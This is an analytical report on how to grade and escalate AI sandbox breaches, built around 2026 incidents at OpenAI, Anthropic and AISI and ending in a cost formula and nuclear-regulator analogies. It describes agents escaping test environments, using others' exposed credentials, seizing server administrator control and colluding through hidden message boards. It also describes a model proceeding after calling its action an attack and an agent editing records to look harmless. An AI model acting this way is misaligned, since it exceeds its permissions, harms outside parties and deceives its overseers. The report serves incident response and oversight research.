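IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets out levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (an emergency in which control has fundamentally failed). The levels depend on warning signs, called indicators, which include deception, manipulation and unauthorised resource acquisition (seeking access or resources beyond permitted limits). Level 1 covers indicators seen only in research or controlled evaluations. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. At Level 3, two or more indicators occur together in the same system or context. The description of Level 4 includes three or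 more indicators in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm.

In August, IST placed the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents together at Level 2 because the models had moved from test environments to real ones and all the cases shared one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. But IST called AISI's most serious case the most concerning and found two more indicators in it, deception and manipulation. With three indicators, that case seems to belong at Level 3 or higher on IST's own scale. It is unclear from the scale's wording whether three indicators are enough for Level 4 or whether there must also be widespread incidents and measurable harm. Even the Hugging Face break-in, in which IST found two indicators, appears to meet the description of Level 3.

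Part of the difficulty is that IST modelled its scale on public warnings such as Britain's terrorism threat levels, which describe the general danger in a country, not the seriousness of a single incident. One level for the whole field may well help a minister decide how worried to be, but the scale doesn't help an engineer rank a list of forty events, because it puts everything from a brief intrusion to a four-day attack at Level 2.

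The three scales therefore agree on very little about this case, and none uses the facts a tester could establish first, such as what the model accessed and who owned it.

### Grading by the model's intent

Many people would grade a breach by what the model was trying to do, because a model that reaches the internet by mistake seems much less dangerous than one that knows it is breaking out. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) makes this distinction in its advice for far larger emergencies. It prescribes deliberate, authorised countermeasures for adversarial cases, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, and automatic cut-offs, set up in advance, for accidental ones.

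Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how hard it is to make that judgement quickly. In July the company described the break-ins by its models as closer to operational failures. It said the models had attacked real companies apparently because they believed the companies were part of the exercise. The main evidence was that the models kept writing this in their reasoning. On 9 September, about seven weeks after staff found the first cases, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It also said its July explanation had relied too heavily on the model's own account of its beliefs.

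The new assessment required several kinds of experiment. In one, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run individually, without the surrounding history. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly said so for only about 1% during the run. In another, the researchers restarted the model from a point just before it committed to uploading its malicious package and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with actions outside the sandbox about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence.

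In reruns where the model received an explicit message that the host was on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. This is fairly strong evidence of recklessness, because weaker signs of real danger changed what the model wrote but left its actions much the same.

The evidence about what the model knew is weaker. Mythos 5 gave contradictory answers to follow-up questions, and it was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that its operators would not read the reply (27% against 13%). Examining the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. After seven weeks with full access to the model, the company could describe the behaviour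 much better but still couldn't say with confidence what the model had believed. The diagnosis also doesn't fit either category in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* very well. A reckless model that stays on its assigned task is not trying to undermine human control, but calling its behaviour an accident understates the recklessness.

Ranking breaches by intent can also give a different order from ranking them by harm. In September Anthropic rated the behaviour in three of its incidents by colour, from green for less concerning to red for more concerning. Mythos 5 received two reds and an orange. Claude Opus 4.7 received one green and two yellows, partly because it had correctly recognised that its target was a real company. Opus 4.7's reasoning was more honest, but it probably did more harm. It downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted an account, whereas Anthropic believes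 that the 15 outside machines that ran Mythos 5's package all belonged to security firms that install suspicious packages on purpose, in isolated environments.

When somebody has to grade a breach within hours, there is a nearly decisive case against lowering the grade because the model thought it was being tested. On the first day, a reviewer has the transcript and perhaps a network log. The model's reasoning in the transcript misled Anthropic in July, and the same kind of reasoning misled its monitor. A model that has convinced itself it is in a simulation will also leave a record full of innocent explanations, so the reviewer is likely to underrate the breach, which is the worse mistake. If that belief had lowered the grade, the most serious of Anthropic's cases would have been among the easiest to dismiss.

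A model's motive still matters when deciding how to prevent another breach. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to proceed when researchers gave it clues that nobody had authorised the attack, whereas hints that the internet was real did little to stop Mythos 5. A clearer prompt might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, while the Mythos 5 incident calls for changes in training. Investigators can take weeks to work this out, but the decision whether to pause a test or warn an account's owner has to come sooner, and it is usually the same for both models.

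Reviewers can record actions that partly stand in for intent and don't require them to infer what the model believed. When someone publicly challenged the code that AISI's agent had submitted, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Mythos 5 wrote that uploading its package to the real registry would be an attack and "not okay", and then carried on. Both facts are visible in the written record and should raise a breach's grade on the first day. OpenAI is planning roughly similar escalation triggers, such as attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and getting past another company's security controls. AISI published its report a week after the alert, while acknowledging that it did not know when, or how far, the agent had understood that its targets were real.

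The first grade can then be provisional. Reviewers should be able to raise or lower it when facts are corrected, as when OpenAI's relay turned out to involve full control of a customer's container. They should also be able to raise it after later findings about motive, but probably not lower it, since an exposed password remains exposed whatever the motive. On that basis, a reviewer could grade the fetched manual page in a few minutes. The model gained no special access, the site's owner has nothing to fix and no one else noticed. The grade could rise if the prompt included an instruction not to use the internet, or if the network gap was wide enough that nothing else would have stopped an attack.

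## When a breach should reach someone who can stop the test

A grade is only useful if it reaches someone who can act on it. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings before its models broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. One explanation is that the company's escalation threshold was too high, so small events never reached the people who could have stopped the tests. We can check this at least roughly against the timeline in OpenAI's technical report.

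In the table, "the server" is the internal package server from which OpenAI's agents fetched software.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent wrote an unexpected file to the server | No sign that anyone did | A recording threshold that covers unexpected files |
| 8 May | An agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the server | No sign that anyone did | A recording threshold that covers failed attempts |
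| 12 May | An agent left a note on the server for other agents | No sign that anyone did | An escalation threshold that covers contact between separate runs |
| 13 May | An agent used a stranger's exposed login token on Hugging Face | No sign that anyone did | An escalation threshold that covers any outsider's credentials |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the server | An internal team saw part of this | An escalation threshold that covers any disallowed internet access |
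| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the internal network | On-call responders | An escalation threshold that leaves no room for judgement |
| 4–5 July | The server failed, and staff found that agents had administrator control | Leaders of the security response | OpenAI's existing threshold caught it |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its cyber tests | Probably the same leaders | A separate rule for restarts |
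| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, but nobody at OpenAI | Any escalation threshold, with live monitoring |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of credentials | Security staff | OpenAI's existing threshold caught it |

### Events that nobody noticed

The three events of early May happened in training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. The spreadsheet task of 8 May depended on online documents that the agent could not open, so OpenAI had accidentally made it impossible. The agent spent a long time looking for a workaround, and its failed attempt to get out left a file on the server.

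Four days later another agent was missing a file from a protein database. It reasoned that some other agent might have the file, and left a note on the server asking for it. It didn't need to hack anything, because the shared login OpenAI had given its agents for installing software also let them write files. By the next day other agents were finding such notes and adding their own.

On 13 May an agent in the same training experiment needed the same file. It guessed that the file came from Hugging Face and searched for it there with someone else's login token, which was already exposed on the internet. The experiment allowed some internet access, so going online was not a violation, but that permission did not cover using another person's login.

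A lower escalation threshold would have changed nothing here, because nobody had noticed anything to escalate. OpenAI was already running monitors that read models' reasoning in many of its large training runs, but it doesn't say in its report whether these runs were among them.

A report of any single event would also probably not have prevented the July break-in. The April file meant nothing by itself. A report about the token would have been more likely to help, since its owner could have cancelled it and Hugging Face might have searched for others. But in July the agents used a batch of 14 tokens that one of them had found in a public dataset, and a warning about one token in May might not have led anyone to that dataset.

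The April file may not be the earliest relevant event either. In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of model misbehaviour. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in one of them, models uploaded data to public file-hosting sites in October and January without asking the user.

### What an internal team saw in late May

On 26 May, agents first got onto the internet through the server, partly by using information from the message board. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and some cases of disallowed internet access. This is the first point in the timeline when a person knew something was wrong.

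Forty days later, the leaders handling the July outage still did not know about the board. OpenAI doesn't name the team or say whom it told, so the team may have told its own managers. But the information didn't reach the people who had to decide what to do about the server. This is the second kind of failure, in which someone detects the event but the right people don't hear about it.

The likely cause is that it wasn't obvious who should handle the event. OpenAI says that such behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety or security incident. A researcher might see the notes as an interesting quirk of the model, while a security engineer might see a compromised server as a software fault. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* reports that even after the break-in, the company at first understood it mainly as a security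 issue.

Something similar seems to have happened with a second message board. According to Willison's timeline, agents were posting to a dormant German wiki for programmers from 24 May. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a report by independent researchers, counts about 18,000 posts from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents' task was harmless web research, and they were probably not the group that attacked Hugging Face.

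The researchers believe that OpenAI had found this board. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that visitors from OpenAI's network addresses came to the wiki just before the posts stopped, and concludes that the company knew before the Hugging Face break-in. The evidence for the date is circumstantial, but OpenAI has not denied knowing about the wiki. It treated the episode as a research finding, not an incident, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure*. If the security staff were not told because of that classification, two warnings failed to reach them.

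Late May was probably the most valuable of the missed chances. The research model that later led the attack was in training during May and June, while the board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of its agents for communicating through improvised channels, and thinks this made them more likely to do so again in tests. If someone had closed the server and paused training in May, the model might not have picked up the habit. By late June it already had the habit, and a pause could only have contained the model.

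### The decision of 27 June

On 27 June a security tool detected a port sweep, in which one machine checks which services others offer. Intruders do this to look for a way in. The on-call responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks that OpenAI was running. They also found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to the rest of the network. They then advised that the test did not need to stop.

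This is a clear example of the third kind of failure. A tool detected the problem, and the people who investigated it described it mostly correctly but judged it minor.

The responders could have found that agents had gained administrator control of the server the previous evening and created two administrator accounts. They apparently missed this, because OpenAI says it discovered the administrator-level control during the July response. By 29 June agents were running their own commands on the server. On 4 July they used it so heavily that it failed, and OpenAI took it offline only after that.

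In the responders' defence, port sweeps are normal in a hacking test, stopping a large test is expensive, and OpenAI doesn't report that the responders knew of any contact with outside systems. But the message board and the stepping stone were not part of the ExploitGym assignment, in which an agent works alone to attack one particular piece of software.

A written rule would have served them better than their own judgement. What they knew on 27 June would have met two of the escalation triggers OpenAI is now drafting, one for getting round a boundary and one for unauthorised coordination. Those triggers would have required them to report the matter to someone more senior even if they thought it harmless.

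OpenAI has not explained the advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning by employees. It is therefore unclear whether the responders had no rule to follow or followed a rule that told them to carry on. The report says only that they "advised", so it is also unclear who made the decision. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, so more may come out.

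### The July repair and the restart

OpenAI responded quickly to the outage. It opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and found the administrator accounts. It took the server offline, saved its contents as evidence and revoked the agents' login. Less than six hours after opening the incident, it had a rebuilt server running with the known route to administrator control blocked. On 6 July it reported the flaw to the company that makes the server software. The rebuild also wiped the message board as a side effect.

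Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the public internet through a different flaw. By that afternoon, agents had a new message board that used folder names instead of file contents. The break-in at Hugging Face began three days later.

The matter had reached senior people and they acted on it, so the escalation threshold was not to blame for this. But they repaired the server without asking why agents kept attacking it. They didn't know about the late-May sighting or grasp the significance of the board that the on-call staff had described a week earlier. Still, they knew that models under test had taken administrator control of a shared server, which seems reason enough to look into the models' behaviour before restarting.

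A last, small warning came on 6 July, when the rebuilt server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. The attempts were evidence that something inside was still trying to get out, though someone could also have read the rejections as proof that the repair worked. About 35 hours later, an attempt succeeded. A failed attempt straight after a repair should probably be reported to whoever approved the repair.

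Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to an AI system that sorts the company's security alerts. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, the day after its own alert.

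### How much of this is hindsight

Any disaster looks predictable once someone has listed the events that led to it, because the list leaves out similar events that weren't followed by a disaster. OpenAI put its timeline together after reviewing millions of transcripts with monitoring tuned to find this kind of behaviour, and nobody had such a list in May. Agents probe their surroundings and look for shortcuts all the time, and most of the cheating that OpenAI finds is looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of code.

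Even the events in the table may not all be connected. Also on 26 May, agents used exposed Hugging Face tokens to set up a relay on that company's platform. This happened during unrelated research work, and OpenAI has no evidence that it was connected with the July attack, although it looks like preparation for it in hindsight.

The best argument against placing too much weight on 27 June is that closing one route didn't stop the agents from finding another. If the responders had stopped the test that day, OpenAI would probably have fixed the server and started again, roughly as it did on 5 July. The agents would then have found another way out, perhaps a week earlier than they did. An early warning helps only if someone uses it to find out what is causing the behaviour.

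These arguments largely excuse OpenAI for missing the file of 20 April and the failed attempt of 8 May. They are much weaker for late May and 27 June, because by then people inside the company had seen the problem and could describe it without hindsight. OpenAI is slightly inconsistent about this. Its technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary, published the same day, says "should have".

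The idea that a high threshold hid the warnings is therefore only partly right. It fits late May and 27 June fairly well, but catching the earlier events would have required better detection, and the people handling the restart needed to ask a better question.

Almost all of this rests on OpenAI's own account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms much of what the agents did from 7 July, but the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's response were outside its scope, so no outsider has checked the decision of 27 June. The public account has also shifted. After a talk by OpenAI staff in August, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had discovered the agents' messages and shut the operation down in early July. According to the later report, the leaders of the July response didn't know that the board existed. OpenAI also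 hasn't published how many other alerts its staff were handling in those weeks, so it is hard to say how unreasonable it was to let one of them pass.

### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI's new rules address several of these failures. The company now requires monitors to read a model's reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. When a monitor finds something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.

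OpenAI then expects the staff it has paged to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the responders looked for a reason to stop and didn't find one. Under the new rule they would need a reason to continue, and judging the event to be minor would not be enough. The responders confirmed that the June alert was genuine, so under this rule they should have paused.

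That holds only if the alert counts as one of the most severe, such as the violation of a critical security boundary. Agents that use a shared server as a stepping stone would probably qualify, but a hurried responder could argue otherwise. In August, OpenAI was still developing the framework that is to assign responses to each level of severity, so much depends on which alerts it decides to count as most severe.

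Paging people at any hour matters because breaches and alerts can come on weekends and holidays. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came on a Saturday and a Sunday. The server failed on Saturday 4 July, a public holiday in the United States, and the break-in began the following Saturday. Hugging Face drew the same lesson and now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The alert of 19 July also offers some evidence on whether 30 minutes is fast enough. It came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents took control of an underlying machine and read 956 stored secrets, starting at about 14:43. If staff had heard within 30 minutes and paused the tests 30 minutes later, the tests would have stopped by 13:03, well before the agents reached the secrets. But on 9 July, agents found the login details for an outside storage account at 18:14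 and were using the account by 18:59, 45 minutes later, so a one-hour response would have been too slow.

OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning. But OpenAI tested the monitors on a case where it already knew what had happened. A day's earlier warning is also a modest gain compared with the two weeks between 27 June and the break-in.

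The rules will also name who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify affected parties and approve a restart. This would remove the confusion over who decided what in June. OpenAI is building tools to halt every test of a given kind at once, and a system that ends a test if nobody answers the page. For severe cases, it eventually aims to have a shutdown that needs no human.

Fried and Sabin report that in September OpenAI began letting any employee flag suspected misbehaviour for review by the safety and alignment teams. Employees who think the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders if someone overrules them. This would have given the late-May team a way to report what it had seen. However, the appeal covers only disclosure, and an appeal against a decision to let a test continue would have been more useful on 27 June.

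### Stopping a run without asking anyone

Anthropic has gone further towards automatic stops. Its classifier for internal tests also reacts when a model aggressively probes the sandbox or tries to escape. It ends the task before alerting a human, so nobody has to decide under pressure whether to let the run continue.

Anthropic similarly asks outside evaluators to have their monitors end the exercise and alert a human if the model goes beyond the exercise's scope. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic wants to establish with the evaluator that they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

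The threshold for ending a single run can be low because little is lost by ending one. METR puts the number of agents in OpenAI's July tests in the tens of thousands. If a classifier had wrongly ended a few hundred of those runs, OpenAI could have repeated them. It would be absurd to halt a whole testing programme over the fetched manual page, but ending that one run is reasonable, because access to a page that should have been unreachable means the network setting is wrong.

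However, ending runs one at a time would not have been enough in July. The main board attracted more than 50 agents within a few hours of its first message. If a classifier had ended each of their runs separately, the notes would have stayed on the server for the next agents to find. A second threshold is needed for halting the whole test, and it should consider repetition as well as severity. Sensible triggers would be several runs ending for the same reason on the same day, or a single run leaving something behind for other agents.

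Automatic stops are riskier in training than in testing. A model that loses its reward whenever the classifier catches it may learn to evade detection instead of stopping the behaviour. Anthropic modified the version of the classifier it uses in training to reduce this incentive. In the meantime, it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and at the end of August some still needed a manual review or an updated classifier.

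Acting early in training can still cause little delay. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to win a reward meant for honesty. The model hadn't broken into anything. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks that had encouraged the behaviour and resumed from an earlier version. This did not prevent later break-ins by Anthropic's models, but OpenAI's late-May sighting warranted a similar response.

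Neither company has published full criteria for restarting. After July OpenAI began to approve each type of work separately, with monitoring and limits on network access. That is a clear improvement on the restart of 7 July. The person who approves a restart should also have a written explanation of why the model crossed the boundary and a list of earlier events on the same system, including failed attempts. On 7 July such a list would have included the late-May sighting and the alert of 27 June.

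## Calculating where the cut-off should lie

A list of earlier events helps the person approving a restart only if it is short enough to read. On a busy system, a list of every failed connection could run to thousands of lines. Lowering any of the four thresholds catches more faults, but somebody then has to handle more reports that reveal no fault. A simple formula shows what this trade-off depends on, though most of its inputs are guesses.

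### A rule based on cost

The rule is to report an event when

p × r × L > c

Here p is the chance that the event points to a fault that will cause a serious breach if nobody fixes it, L is the loss from that breach, r is the share of the risk that reporting removes, and c is the cost of handling the report. The left-hand side is the average loss that one report prevents.

The cut-off for p is therefore c ÷ (r × L). If we assume that handling a report costs $2,000 (c), a serious breach costs $10 million (L) and reporting halves the risk (r = 0.5), the cut-off is 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. Handling 2,500 reports at that probability would cost $5 million and prevent an average of $5 million in breach losses.

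The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Cut-off for p | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0004 | 1 in 2,500 |
| The breach costs $1 million | 0.004 | 1 in 250 |
| The breach costs $1 billion | 0.000004 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Reporting removes 5% of the risk | 0.004 | 1 in 250 |
| Handling costs $20, as for a log entry | 0.000004 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Handling costs $100,000, as for a public notice | 0.02 | 1 in 50 |

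The work a report requires depends heavily on who receives it. A program can write a log entry, and a person may spend a few minutes checking it. Before a public notice, engineers have to confirm the facts, lawyers have to review the text, and somebody has to contact the victims and remove details that would help an attacker. The same event can therefore be well above the cut-off for logging but well below the cut-off for publishing.

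The benefit varies too. A log entry that nobody reads removes no risk. If logging an event removes only 0.5% of the risk, the cut-off for a $20 entry goes back up to 1 in 2,500. If a developer has already fixed the fault, telling an authority mainly helps other developers with the same fault. That benefit can still be large, since several developers used the firm behind Anthropic's four incidents.

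A developer that looks only at its own interests will set the cut-off too high, because it will count embarrassment as a cost of reporting and leave out losses that fall on strangers or on its competitors. An authority should exclude the embarrassment and include those losses, so it shouldn't simply accept a developer's figures for c and L.

For the network gap behind the fetched manual page, one might estimate p from Anthropic's July search, which found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs that might have had internet access, or about 0.00004 per run. At that rate, leaving the gap open for ten more runs would give a 0.0004 chance of a break-in, which is just enough to justify a $2,000 report.

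Ten is probably too low, because nothing suggests that those break-ins cost anywhere near $10 million each. If a break-in costs $100,000, the gap would have to stay open for nearly 1,000 runs. But some of the 141,006 runs may have had no internet access, so the rate for runs with access could be higher. Either way, the number of further runs that will use the same network is what matters, and the testers can look it up.

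### Why break-ins are too rare to show a trend

Taken together, reports can also show whether testing is becoming safer. Break-ins alone are too rare to show this. Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about 0.43 per 10,000. At that rate, a developer that does another 10,000 similar, independent runs has a 65% chance of seeing no break-ins (e^−0.43). If the underlying rate doubles, the chance is still 43%.

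A clean record over 10,000 runs is therefore weak evidence of safety. Two or more break-ins would also be weak evidence of a problem, since they would occur about 7% of the time at the old rate and 21% of the time at the doubled rate.

Suppose that minor breaches are 100 times as common as break-ins, though no developer has published the real ratio. The same 10,000 runs would contain about 43 minor breaches at the old rate and 85 at the doubled rate. At the old rate, the count would usually fall between 30 and 55, so 85 would be easy to notice. To get the same counts from break-ins alone, the developer would need a million runs in each period.

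The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the runs are independent. Four of the six runs attacked the same company, so there were arguably three events, not six. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, warns that a shared environment or a shared model can make runs fail together. Bouke's formula for dependent runs gives a chance of between 0.004% and 43% that at least one break-in occurs in 10,000 runs.

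Minor breaches also cluster, since one bad network setting can produce dozens in an afternoon. If they came in groups of ten, chance alone would raise the count from 43 to 80 or more about 7% of the time. Developers should therefore count root causes as well as events.

Developers should also publish the number of test runs. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that incident databases cannot be used to measure risk without data on how widely people use the systems and how many incidents go unreported. Self-driving cars are an exception, because mandatory reporting makes it possible to calculate incidents per mile. Calculating a rate is easier for developers running tests than in either of these cases, because they already know how many runs they started.

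Even if a report includes the number of runs, a better monitor will find more breaches and make testing look more dangerous. A useful report would also note any change in monitoring and count breaches separately for each grade of seriousness.

### The cost of reading everything

The first pass of Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts. If people rather than Claude had read them, at one minute each, the work would have taken about 153,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 77 people. One minute is also very little time to review a run that can last more than a day.

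The cost rule could justify using human reviewers. At $60 an hour, they would have cost $9.2 million. With the original values of r and L, this would have been worth paying if the pile contained two faults that would otherwise have caused serious breaches. But finding 77 people who can recognise a subtle breach would be much harder than paying them, and keeping them alert would be harder still.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the balance between sensitive detection and alert fatigue as an unsolved problem. At a cut-off of 1 in 2,500, a reviewer who handles 20 reports a day could go 125 working days between reports that matter. Few people would still be reading carefully by then. If fatigue reduced r from 0.5 to 0.05, the cut-off would have to rise to 1 in 250, so setting the threshold too low partly defeats its purpose.

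Sampling lets reviewers estimate how common minor breaches are without reading every transcript. They could read a random 10,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts in 167 hours at the same speed. If they found 43 minor breaches, the true rate would probably be between 30 and 58 per 10,000. However, any particular transcript would have only a 0.1% chance of being in the sample. Software still needs to check every transcript for serious breaches, and reviewers can sample the transcripts it doesn't flag.

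Reporting minor breaches as a total reduces the cost of telling an authority. Sidhu and colleagues note that wider mandatory reporting may burden reporters and authorities, especially if people have to read each report. They also cite the argument that some harms look insignificant individually but are severe in aggregate. A yearly total would reveal many of these without requiring separate reports. If a single $2,000 report covers 1,000 minor breaches, each costs $2 to handle. Including a breach in a total does much less good than reporting it separately, but even if it removes just 1% of the risk, the cut-off is 1 in 50,000.

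### How the US nuclear regulator sets its cut-off

Other dangerous industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for AI. The Accident Sequence Precursor programme, run by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), is especially relevant here because its analysts calculate the probability that each event would end in core damage, meaning serious damage to the reactor's fuel.

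According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the idea came from a review group in 1978, and the NRC set up the programme after the Three Mile Island accident the following year. A separate rule already requires plant operators to report certain events. A contractor screens out about 85% of these reports using written criteria, and NRC analysts study the rest.

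The analysts use a computer model of each plant, built partly from event trees. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that an event tree starts with one failure and branches each time a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail. The analysts mark whatever failed in the real event as failed and generally leave everything else at its normal failure rate. They then add up the probabilities of the branches that end in core damage. If equipment was broken but nothing else went wrong, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

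The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page currently classes an event with a probability of at least 1 in a million as a precursor, at least 1 in 10,000 as an "important" precursor, and at least 1 in 1,000 as a "significant" one, which the NRC includes in its reports to Congress. At some plants, the precursor cut-off is higher for events such as a reactor shutdown or a power failure, which excludes routine shutdowns.

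A cut-off of 1 in a million is 400 times lower than the 1 in 2,500 worked out above, but the potential loss is also far greater. The cost rule gives 1 in a million if core damage costs $100 billion, reporting removes half the risk and handling one event costs $50,000. These three figures are again assumptions, but none is absurd.

The programme's workload is small. Operators filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Screening removed 141, and analysts examined the other 24. The year's total was ten precursors, including one from an inspection rather than an operator's report. Over the ten years to 2024 there were 74 precursors, the fewest in any decade of the programme. Two were important and none was significant. The last significant precursor was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, where the faults included a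 damaged reactor lid.

Seventy-four events are far more informative than a count of core-damage accidents, which would presumably have been zero every year. Trends are still hard to establish. Emergency diesel generators accounted for 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, which equalled the programme's record, but the ten-year statistical test showed no significant increase.

The number of precursors is also a poor measure of total risk, because the two important ones made up about 65% of it. The NRC therefore publishes both the count and an index that adds up the risk from all the precursors. An AI developer could do the same if it had the probabilities.

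### A storm that damaged no fuel

One of the two important precursors was at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. On 10 August 2020, a windstorm damaged all six of the plant's outside power sources, and the reactor shut down. Two emergency diesel generators powered the safety systems. About ten hours later, debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water, and operators bypassed the strainer. They restored outside power to these systems about 25 hours after losing it. Inspectors found no more than minor problems in the plant's response.

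The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) treats the power failure and the clogged strainer as certain. It counts a fire pump as unavailable at first, because the pump was under maintenance, and assumes that nobody could restore outside power within 12 hours. The generators had worked, but to find out how much the plant had depended on them, the analysis keeps their normal chance of failing.

The calculated probability of core damage was 8 in 10,000, more than 400 times this plant's cut-off of 1.8 in a million. In the most likely path to core damage, which accounted for about 35% of that probability, both generators fail, then both high-pressure systems for pumping water into the reactor fail, and nobody restores power within half an hour. The NRC passed these conclusions on to other plants in an information notice (NRC, 2021).

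The figure is quite uncertain. The analyst's range ran from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 1,000, and the estimate was about ten times higher when the analysis left out the plant's portable backup equipment. But even the bottom of the range was more than 50 times the cut-off, so the event counted as a precursor despite the uncertainty.

This probability describes how close one past event came to disaster, whereas the p in the cost rule also depends on how often something similar will happen again. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster is much more worrying if it will recur every week.

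### Estimating the odds for AI tests

The nuclear method needs a map of what can go wrong and a failure rate for each part. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that people dispute both for catastrophic AI risks. Modeling a sandbox is a much narrower problem, and Bouke's model of one needs only a few numbers.

Bouke treats a run as a series of attempts. In each one, the agent may finish the task, stop safely, get outside its permitted scope or carry on. The chance of getting outside that scope is a × b, where a is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and b is the chance that the environment lets it through.

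Suppose this chance is 1 in 1,000 for each action in a run of 1,900 actions, about the length of Mythos 5's. If the task is impossible and the agent never gives up, it will get out about 85% of the time. If it is as likely to give up as to get out at each action, the figure falls to 49%. A broken quit command, like the one in Anthropic's January incident, is therefore worth reporting even when the model has done nothing wrong.

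Researchers can measure a and b separately if they record blocked attempts. In one evaluation that Bouke cites, 23 of 25 runs attempted a prohibited action but only 3 succeeded. Only 11 of the 102 evaluations in Bouke's audit clearly separated blocked attempts from successful ones, and none reported all the data required for the full model. The 22 incident reports in the audit didn't include the number of attempts that failed before one worked. Counting blocked requests for manual pages would help provide this missing data with almost no extra effort.

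Existing figures can at least help identify which minor breaches deserve a higher p. Bouke calculates from OpenAI's data that a task no model had ever solved was about 47 times as likely to come up on the OpenAI agents' message board as a task that some model had solved. A minor breach during an apparently impossible task is therefore probably a worse sign than the same breach during an easy one.

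Another approach is to extrapolate from ordinary tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each query was to produce a bad response and used the highest of these probabilities to forecast what would happen with up to 1,000 times as many queries. This could reveal a problem before it occurs. But *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows that such forecasts can be much too low when the test lacks a rare kind of input. In its experiments, forecasts of offensive responses based on toxic prompts from real users were too low for all eleven models.

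Anthropic's incidents involved this kind of missing input. Anthropic says it had never tested a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. Extrapolating from its existing tests would not have been a reliable guide to that situation.

AI developers have a big advantage over the NRC because they can rerun an event, while the NRC can only model what else might have happened at Duane Arnold. Anthropic's internal research model eventually stopped its attack, but when researchers restarted it from earlier points in the transcript, it kept attacking in most of the reruns. The share of reruns in which it did so is a direct but rough estimate of how close the event came to being worse, and it is far above any plausible cut-off.

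Reruns are much less useful for showing that a minor breach is safe to ignore. If a model fetches a manual page and then behaves well in 100 reruns, the chance of something worse could still be as high as 3%. It would take about 7,500 clean reruns to be 95% confident that the chance was below 0.0004. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. But the method estimates the chance of a harmful response to a single query, and nobody has shown that it works for a run of 1,900 actions.

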